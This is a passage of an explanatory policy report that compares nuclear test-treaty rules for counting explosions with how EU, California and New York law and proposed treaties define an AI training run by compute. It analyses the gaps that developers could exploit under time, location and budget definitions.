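| 26 September 1981 | Astrakhan | 2 | 4 minutes | About 17 kt |
| 16 October 1982 | Astrakhan | 4 | 5 minutes | 39 kt |
| 7 July 1983 | Karachaganak | 3 | 5 minutes | 40.5 kt |
| 24 September 1983 | Astrakhan | 6 | 5 minutes | 51 kt |
| 21 July 1984 | Karachaganak | 3 | 5 minutes | 40.5 kt |
| 27 October 1984 | Astrakhan | 2 | 5 minutes | 6.4 kt |

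Only one of the six series adds up to more than 50 kt. The crews used nearly the same interval for a series that totalled 6.4 kt, so a wish to avoid the 50 kt requirement does not explain the pattern. The yields also fit the concern about shaking. Each explosion at Karachaganak, which was further from large towns, was 13.5 kt, while all but one of the explosions at Astrakhan were 8.5 kt or less.

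### How a quota would reward bunching

A limit on yield gives a state a reason to spread its explosions out, whereas a limit on the number of tests would give it a reason to group them, because several devices fired together would count as only one test.

Suppose the threshold treaty had allowed ten weapon tests a year and used the 1990 definition of a test. A state could have put eight devices in one tunnel, as the Soviet Union did in October 1990, and fired them within 0.1 seconds. It could have tested 80 devices a year this way. The 150 kt limit would still have applied to each test, so the eight devices could have averaged no more than about 19 kt. That would have been enough for many purposes, given how many Soviet tests were below 20 kt.

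A longer window makes a yield limit stricter, because more explosions count towards the same 150 kt, but it makes a quota looser, because a state can fit more devices into each test. If the gap limits for peaceful explosions defined a test, a quota alone would allow any number of devices in each one.

The sliding scale that Soviet ministries wanted in 1974, with separate allowances for explosions of different sizes, would have given states reasons both to group explosions and to space them apart. A state that had used up its allowance of 500 kt explosions could have fired three more 500 kt devices together and counted them as one explosion above a megaton. If it had used up its megaton allowance instead, it could have spaced the three devices apart and counted them separately.

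Counting devices instead of tests would remove the reward for bunching, but this kind of quota would depend on inspectors at the site.

### Why a total ban needs no unit

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 avoids the problem of counting explosions by permitting none. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* quotes the treaty's ban on "any nuclear weapons test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" and explains that it applies whatever the yield. Firing two devices breaks the ban whether they count as one explosion or two, so a pause between them makes no difference.

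A total ban still needs a definition of a nuclear explosion. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the negotiators agreed to ban any "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction", meaning one that keeps growing by itself. States can therefore argue about whether a very small experiment crossed that line, but they do not have to decide how many experiments make up one test. The treaty has not entered into force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so.

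A recent dispute concerns whether two seismic events in western China were nuclear explosions. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, quotes Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that monitors the ban, as saying that its instruments detected two very small events 12 seconds apart on 22 June 2020. Their coordinates are nearly 60 km apart. Schneider suggests that both may have been nuclear explosions, but Floyd's statement describes them only as seismic events.

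If both explosions were nuclear and took place at a weapon test site, they would count as two tests under the threshold treaty, and each would be lawful at such a low yield. Under a total ban, the 12 seconds and 60 km between them would not matter legally, because even one nuclear explosion of any size would be a violation.

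## How current rules define one AI training run

The European Union, California and New York all regulate AI developers by how much computation they use to train a model. Each places extra duties on developers who exceed a set level, but none bans training. Like the 150 kt limit, these thresholds need a rule for what to add together. All three add up the computation that went into one model, with no time or distance limit on what counts.

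### Training compute and training stages

The AI model behind a chatbot is a huge set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by repeatedly feeding it text, comparing its output with the output they want, and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate it. One starts from the model's design. For many large language models,

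*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens of text takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The other method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the seconds they are in use, *H* their top speed and *U* the average share of that speed they reach. If the number of chips changes, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. A month in which the chips are idle adds nothing to the total and doesn't reset it.

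Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The developer may then continue training on a smaller, carefully selected dataset, such as mathematics and code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular job or style. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually a larger one.

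An explosion is over almost at once, but AI training continues until the developer stops it. At any point the developer can save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, and resume training from it a day or a year later, on different machines and with a different method. Two teams can also continue training from the same checkpoint in different ways. One engineer might count a model's whole training history as a single run while another counts a new run at every restart, even though the finished weights would be the same.

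### The European Union's count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

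The Act does not define a training run, but the European Commission's non-binding guidelines define the life of a model. It begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", and everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The guidelines set no end date and no maximum pause. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft allowed a provider's own modifications to create a new model, but the final text does not.

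As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines sort the less obvious items as follows:

| Counted | Need not be counted |
|---|---|
| Any compute that directly updates the weights | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data (text written by a model for use in training), including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
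| Training any existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects this test to exempt most fine-tuning.

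On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers that break these rules. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU also amended the Act in July 2026, but *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no changes to the 10²⁵ presumption.

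### California and New York

California's AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition sets no time limit on these later changes and does not mention the location of the computers.

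A developer that crosses the threshold must publish a report on the model when releasing it. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally to the state.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as certain models distilled from these, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that removed the cost test and the rule on distillation. The new definition, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's almost word for word and also has no time or distance limit. A federal law could still override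 both state laws, since the White House was urging Congress in March to override state AI laws.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated later training as a separate event. According to the California Assembly's analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a new covered model. Two rounds of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have reached that threshold only if they were added together, which raises the same question as two nuclear devices in neighbouring shafts: whether to count them as one event. SB 53 avoids this question by adding every later round to the original total.

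### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for more of it eight months later.

| Stage | Running total | EU (10²⁵) | California, and New York from 2027 (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10²⁵ | Over the line one-seventh of the way through | Below the line |
| First reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²⁵ | Same model, duties continue | Below the line |
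| Second reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Same model, duties continue | Over the line halfway through this stage |

In the EU, the developer must estimate its total compute before the large pretraining run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Each of the three stages exceeds that threshold by itself, so the later stages do not change whether the law applies, and counting the stages separately would produce three regulated models instead of one.

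No single stage reaches 10²⁶, so a rule that treated each stage as its own run would never apply. The two states add the stages together, so the version released after the second round is a frontier model, though one released after the first round is not.

The developer's plans also matter under SB 53, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it has trained or begun to train a frontier model for which it "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power. If the company planned all three stages from the start, it arguably qualified on the first day of pretraining. If it did not decide on the second round until eight months later, it qualified when that round began. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE amendments uses the same words.

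Errors in the compute estimate could hide the final stage of training. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could stay within that margin while reporting 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁶. Both figures exceed a limit of 10²⁵, but with a limit of 10²⁶ the same margin could let the model appear to fall below it. SB 53's definition includes no margin for error.

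### Counting by model ancestry

All three laws use some form of counting by ancestry, in which a model's total includes the compute used to train the weights it started from, plus whatever its developer adds. If a developer trains a checkpoint with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then trains two versions from it with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP apiece, each version's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The checkpoint's compute counts toward both totals, although the developer used it only once, for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP altogether.

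This resembles the chain in the peaceful explosions treaty, where each explosion had to be close to another but the row had no maximum length. Models, though, are linked by inherited weights, so no pause can break the chain. In the EU's terms, a developer that always continues from its latest weights would only ever have one model. To reset the count, it would have to start again from random weights and lose the work, which is a much greater burden than waiting six seconds between explosions.

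The method works well when one developer improves one model in successive steps, but it is less reliable when models are merged, trained on each other's outputs or transferred to another developer.

**Merged models.** A developer can average the weights of two models to make a third. The EU guidelines require the developer to count the compute that trained both, but do not explain how to count a checkpoint that both models were trained from. Suppose a checkpoint took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the developer trains two versions from it with another 10²⁴ each, then merges them. Adding the two versions' totals gives 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. Counting the shared pretraining once gives 9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The second method is surely right, because those operations happened only once. SB 53 does not mention merging, and its phrase "the original training run" seems to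 assume that every model has only one.

A small "student" model can learn a great deal from a large one through distillation, without inheriting any of its weights. The EU guidelines leave out the compute that trained the large model, so the count for a student of a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model can start from zero. New York's original rule covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million, even if the student used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Neither approach is satisfactory, because the EU's can miss most of the computation behind a capable student, while New York's could have covered a student above the $5 million threshold that had learned only one narrow task from a large model.

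The EU exclusion is also hard to square with the Commission's broad definition of a model's life, which covers all later development by the same provider. If that includes distillation, a provider's own small student model could count as part of the large model and fall under the same obligations, while an identical student made by another company would not.

**Synthetic data from a larger model.** In the EU, a student model's total excludes the compute used to train its parent but includes the compute used to generate private training text. Suppose a student has 100 billion weights and trains on ten trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model with 500 billion weights generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so this adds 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 7 × 10²⁴.

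If the developer kept only one sample in ten, however, the larger model generated ten trillion tokens. That took 10²⁵ FLOP, which raises the student's total to 1.6 × 10²⁵, above the EU line. The developer could cut the total to 6 × 10²⁴ by publishing the data, because the guidelines exempt synthetic data that anyone can obtain. The Commission exempts this data because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. As a result, two identical models can have very different totals. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, and a court could easily decide that generating the text is not part of the training run.

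**A new developer building on open weights.** If the developer in the earlier example publishes its model after 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a second company does the final 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, the legal result may differ from the one for a single developer, even though the finished weights are the same.

In the EU, the second company has used 22 percent of the original compute, less than a third, so it does not become a provider. Two such modifications would total 44 percent, more than a third. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and do not explain when two rounds of work count as one modification. The Commission avoided this problem only for a model's original provider.

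The result also depends on what the original provider discloses. If the second company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modification of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is well above that, so the company would become a provider because the original total was not disclosed.

If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold. But the first company's own training stayed below the threshold, and the second company's share is too small to make it a provider. Neither has to treat the model as a systemic risk unless the Commission decides that the second company's change was significant anyway.

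SB 53 has a similar gap. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations by one company and 2 × 10²⁵ by another appears to be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used", and the second company used only 2 × 10²⁵ operations. On a strict reading, the model is regulated but has no regulated developer. On a looser reading, the second company's total includes the computing power the first company used to train the weights. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them. The law doesn't cover companies that only use other firms' models or build applications on them, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

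### Proposals to forbid training above a level

Some proposed international agreements would ban training above a certain level of compute, as the threshold treaty banned tests above 150 kt. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the table lists the four that give figures, by first author.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
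| Scher | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for later training | 10²² FLOP |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The model in the worked example would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence or monitoring under the other two.

The choice of unit matters more under a ban. A developer that splits its training to stay below California's line avoids some paperwork, but under a ban it would end up with a model the agreement was meant to prevent. Under strict counting by ancestry, a developer could never further train a model that had reached the limit, even to correct a dangerous fault. A separate allowance for later training, like Scher's, would permit small corrections, but the agreement would have to specify whether ten small rounds use ten allowances or one.

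Miotti and Aguirre also propose limits on computing speed, of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. These come closer to a time limit than anything in the three laws. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years at the lower limit and about four months at the higher one. The limits slow training, but they do not determine when one run ends and another begins.

### Objections to compute thresholds

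*Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a trained model, or let the finished model do more computation each time it answers a question.

Counting by ancestry deals with much of the second and third techniques, because the new model's total includes the compute behind any weights it reuses. It does not help with the first if the small model's full total is low, because the count is then correct and compute is a poor guide to capability. No definition of a training run covers the fourth technique, since answering questions does not change the weights. *Beyond Training* accepts that thresholds are still useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and argues for separate rules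 on what happens after training.

Supporters reply that regulators need a measure they can use early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes compute as a proxy for capability and risk that can trigger an assessment before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is objective and measurable, and that regulators can revise the threshold as technology changes. These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine, but weaker reasons to use it alone to decide which models are safe.

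Verification is a harder problem for ancestry counting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators depend on developers' own figures and cannot independently confirm them or check that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. An inspector cannot tell from a file of weights how many operations produced it, and so would need trustworthy records from every earlier stage, including work by other companies. SB 53 does require California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify a definition when it does so.

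Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of training compute for the most advanced models at about six months. At that rate, their training compute grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months. The final stage in the worked example raised the model's total by 22 percent, which is less than two months of growth. The choice of unit therefore matters most for models near the threshold, and few leading models stay near a fixed threshold for long.

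The EU's threshold is already in this position. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raises the threshold to near the compute totals of current models, the gaps in its one-third test will matter much more.

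## Whether a time window could define a training run

The EU, California and New York count training by a model's ancestry, so a regulator needs records of every stage that produced the model. A time rule like those in the nuclear treaties, but with limits in days instead of seconds, would require only a record of when the computers were training.

### Two candidate rules

A span limit would treat all training within *N* days as one run. A gap limit would treat training as one run until it stops for more than *N* days.

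A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. The assumed speed per chip is about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, based on the figure used in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

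Under a 28-day span limit, no training run on this cluster would count as exceeding the threshold. The cluster could train one model continuously for 364 days and use 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twelve times the threshold, but no 28-day period would contain more than 9.7 × 10²⁵. A span limit combined with a compute threshold only caps the average speed of training. Here the cap is about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and the cluster runs at 4 × 10¹⁹.

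A time window has to be at least as long as the longest training run, or it would split an uninterrupted run into pieces. The longest run could soon last about nine months. But under a 270-day window, ten unrelated models that each took 26 days to train would count as a single run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A gap limit at least counts uninterrupted training as one run. Under a five-day gap limit, the cluster would cross 10²⁶ FLOP on the 29th day of the same run. To stay below the threshold, the developer could train for 28 days, pause for six, and repeat. Evading the rule this way would lengthen the training of a 10²⁷ FLOP model from 289 days to 349.

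Either limit would also need frequent revision. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A cluster ten times as fast as the one above would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

### Checkpoints keep the progress

A developer loses little by pausing a training run, because a checkpoint keeps everything the model has learned. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a developer could stop a run, save the weights and the state of the optimizer (the part of the training software that adjusts the weights), and resume on different hardware. A developer could use a compulsory pause to install better chips.

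Two training stages produce the same model whether they run a month apart or on consecutive days. The effects of separate explosions do not add up in this way, either for testing a bigger weapon or for digging a canal.

Interruptions are also a normal part of training. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's log of training its OPT language model, in which engineers reported that they could train on 128 machines for no more than a day or two at a time before hardware failed. With a gap limit of a few hours, the training that resumed after many of these failures would count as a new run.

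### Alternating between two models

A developer with two models to train can avoid even the idle time by alternating between them. It trains model A for a week, saves a checkpoint, trains model B for a week, then returns to A. Each model goes untrained for seven days between turns, so under a five-day gap limit applied to each model separately, every week of training would count as a new run of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

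After ten weeks, each model has had five weeks of training and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both are over California's threshold, but no counted run has reached a quarter of it. The cluster has run continuously, and training A for five weeks and then B for five would also have taken ten weeks. The only disadvantage of alternating is that A is ready after nine weeks instead of five.

A 30-day gap limit would require a third model. With 16-day turns, training on each model would pause for 32 days between turns, and each turn would use 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with fewer models could use its chips for other work during the gaps. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies already put a lot of computing into experiments with training methods. They also need chips to answer users' questions.

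### Unrelated models on one cluster

The regulator could instead apply the gap limit to the cluster, so that a run would end only when the machines stopped training anything for more than five days. This would catch the alternating developer, because the cluster is never idle. But it would also merge unrelated models. If a company trained a translation model, then a weather model, then a chatbot, with a day between them, all three would count as one run. A cluster that was always busy would have a single run for as long as it operated, and the cluster in the example would pass 10²⁷ FLOP within ten months even if it trained only small models.

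An obvious fix is to also require that training in the same run continue from the same weights. The weather model and the chatbot would then count as separate runs. But the regulator would need records of which weights each stage started from, and a time window was supposed to make those records unnecessary.

If a rule already counts compute by ancestry, adding a time window can lower the total but cannot raise it. The total stays the same unless the developer takes a long break, in which case the window excludes the compute used to train the existing weights, even though the model still benefits from it.

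### How long a pause would have to be

One advantage of a time window is that it requires no proof of intent, whereas California's law can depend on what training a company planned.

A gap limit of many months would also cause a delay that alternating between models could not remove. Under a 180-day limit, the developer would need to rotate among eight models in 26-day turns to keep the cluster busy. Each model would rest for 182 days between turns and take more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

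Developers have good reason not to wait that long. Sevilla and colleagues consider a researcher who wants the most computing for a fixed budget by a fixed deadline. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. If chips improve at a steady exponential rate *g* per year, a short delay *d* raises their performance by a fraction *gd* and cuts a run of length *L* by a fraction *d*/*L*. The two effects balance when

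*L* = 1/*g*

"The Longest Training Run" puts the maximum useful length of a training run at 1/*g* years, where *g* is the annual rate of improvement. A longer run would be overtaken by one that started later on better hardware. The paper estimates *g* at 0.281 for chips alone, which gives a limit of about 3.6 years. Training methods also improve, and adding the paper's estimate of 0.541 for them lowers the limit to 1.2 years.

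More recent estimates are shorter. Epoch AI's update of that analysis puts the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It finds that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gets 4.5 months by also counting the growth of training budgets, which gives developers another reason to start later. Epoch AI leaves out budget growth because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run.

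| Estimate | What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Chips | 3.6 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Chips and training methods | 1.2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, added in 2026 | Chips, methods and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Epoch AI | Chips and training methods | 8.6 months |
| *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* | Chips, training methods and budgets | 4.5 months |

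The closest published proposal to a long gap limit is in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which describes hardware that would enforce rules on AI chips. In its example, the system halts a workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes a three-month delay before a "new" workload can start from the old one's checkpoint. The paper states that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. Nine restarts would be enough, since the first workload is not a restart, so the delays would total 27 months, in addition to the training time.

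That delay would probably make splitting pointless at the current pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. After 27 months, a single permitted run of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore match a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. A developer that waited would end up roughly level with one that had restarted nine times. This slightly understates the second developer's result, because it could adopt some of the new methods along the way.

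This economic pressure weakens if regulation slows the whole field, because there is then less to gain by starting later. For that case, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes that someone evading the rules would be willing to train for up to 740 days. The three-month delays would add about 820 days of waiting, which exceeds even that limit, but six-day pauses would fall far short of it.

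The hardware would still have to recognise a checkpoint. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a log of the computation behind each piece of data, including work done on other chips, which is a form of ancestry counting. The design would admit small amounts of unexplained data without much delay and keep a running total of them, so the delay seems to be aimed at large files of unknown origin, such as an unlabelled checkpoint. Delaying these files is a better use of a time limit than defining a run, because it slows attempts to hide a model's history when that history can't be proven.

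### A computing budget for each period

A regulator could also limit how much computing a company does in a month or a year, instead of defining a run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes such a budget, which could reset at regular intervals or after an audit, and gives 10²¹ FLOP per month as an example. One H100 at the speed assumed above would use that up in 29 days, and the cluster of 100,000 would use it up in 25 seconds.

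The budget would apply to everything the company computes, including failed attempts and models it never releases. It would limit the pace of work, not the size of any one model. With 10²⁶ FLOP per quarter, a company could put 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP into the same model every year. It could also train to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP without a break by using one quarter's budget in the last 29 days of March and the next quarter's in the first 29 days of April. Applying the limit to any 90-day period, instead of to calendar quarters, would prevent the company from using two budgets back to back.

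Barnett's results suggest that compute caps would not slow research into better training methods by much. He catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A monthly budget of the same size would be even looser, because researchers could spread an experiment over several months.

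Splitting a training run is less of a problem for a budget than for a limit on each run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that a developer could get around caps on individual chips by dividing a large run into many small ones. A company-wide budget counts the small runs together, as long as it also covers subsidiaries and partners that might otherwise have their own budgets.

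A budget may also be easier to check. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most computation the company could have done, without seeing any model. Over 90 days, the example cluster would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that hardware operators report their total computation to a government agency, along with a count for each model that includes any fine-tuning. If the declared models accounted for only a small part of the total, the agency could ask what the rest was used for.

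The company might answer that the rest went to serving customers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 percent of its data centre for running finished models and 20 percent for training, when the whole site is working on one large training run. For the example cluster, that lie would reduce the reported training from 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 6.2 × 10²⁵. A budget for all computation would avoid the problem but would also limit how many people could use existing models. A budget for training alone requires a way to distinguish training from running finished models, which is probably the hardest part of checking compliance.

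A limit on computing speed is simpler because an inspector can check it by counting chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run without a time window, but allows at most 16 H100s or their equivalent in one cluster outside monitored sites. They argue that this would make an illegally large run on such a cluster "infeasibly slow". At 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's limit for new training, which supports their claim. The same chips would take only six months to reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of an existing model.

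None of the thresholds that *How to Catch a GPU* lists is a budget per calendar period.

### Calendar periods in US rules

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that used calendar periods only for reporting (Federal Register, 2024). It would have required a company to notify the department each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The company would also have had to report large computing clusters. After a notification, it would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

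The quarters determined when a company reported but did not limit which operations it added together. The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and set no maximum length for a run or for a pause within it. A training run on the example cluster from 11 March to 14 April would use 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first quarter and 4.8 × 10²⁵ in the second. Both figures are below the threshold, but the run's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above it, so the company would have had to report the run.

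The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it only as a proposal. The rule was meant to carry out President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as "now-repealed".

The United States came closer to a real budget with chip exports. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a licence exception that let exporters send each recipient chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,824 each. The allowance would reset each January, but the recipient would keep the chips, so after three years it could run 5,100 of them at once.

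That exception was part of a wider export rule that the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in May 2025. In November 2026 the department formally withdrew most of the rule, including some licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of the same measure, or about 760 H100s. This threshold limits the computing capacity available to those companies at any one time, so it does not reset at the end of the year.

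## Whether a location window could define a training run

A US rule once used location to define a computing cluster for AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report any large computing cluster they owned or were developing. Its interim test covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

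### A definition of a machine

"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even with no cable between A and C. The peaceful explosions treaty joins explosions in the same way, in 40 km steps. A row of explosions could stretch for hundreds of kilometres, but a cluster ended at the edge of the data centre, so two data centres with a 400 Gbit/s cable between them were two clusters. The wording left unclear whether two buildings on one campus were a single data centre.

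About 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the capacity figure at their top speed for 16-bit numbers. The definition did not specify a number format, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so about half as many chips could reach the same figure.

The rule defined a computing cluster, not a training run. A company had to report its cluster's location and computing power even if the chips were idle. The order set a separate threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, with no condition on location.

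The order combined the two tests in only one place, a planned rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The companies would have had to report a customer's training run if the model needed more than 10²⁶ operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the location test. Suppose a customer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model across two data centres, each with a capacity of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Neither site would have held a large enough cluster, so the cloud company would not have had to report the run, even though it used twice the threshold number of operations.

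### Why chips used to sit together

Training a large model takes thousands of chips. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. Each group computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every weight. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. In conventional training they do this at every step, often every few seconds.

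The time for one exchange is roughly

exchange time = signal delay + (data to send ÷ capacity of the link)

The last term is very large on a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, as an example. At 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days, and the 235,000 exchanges needed to train the model would take about 5,000 years.

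The distance between sites matters much less than the capacity of the link connecting them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights. At 16 bits per weight, one exchange involves about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, which a link of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second carries in 0.19 seconds. The signal delay over 4,800 km adds only 0.024 seconds. Since each training step takes almost five seconds, the exchanges would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most.

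Epoch AI estimates the cost of this network at $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Chips sat close together because short, fast links were cheap and convenient, and training has no physical cutoff at 40 km or any other distance.

The 23-site network is only a design, but companies already train across several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although neither company has published the distances between its sites. Epoch AI adds that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

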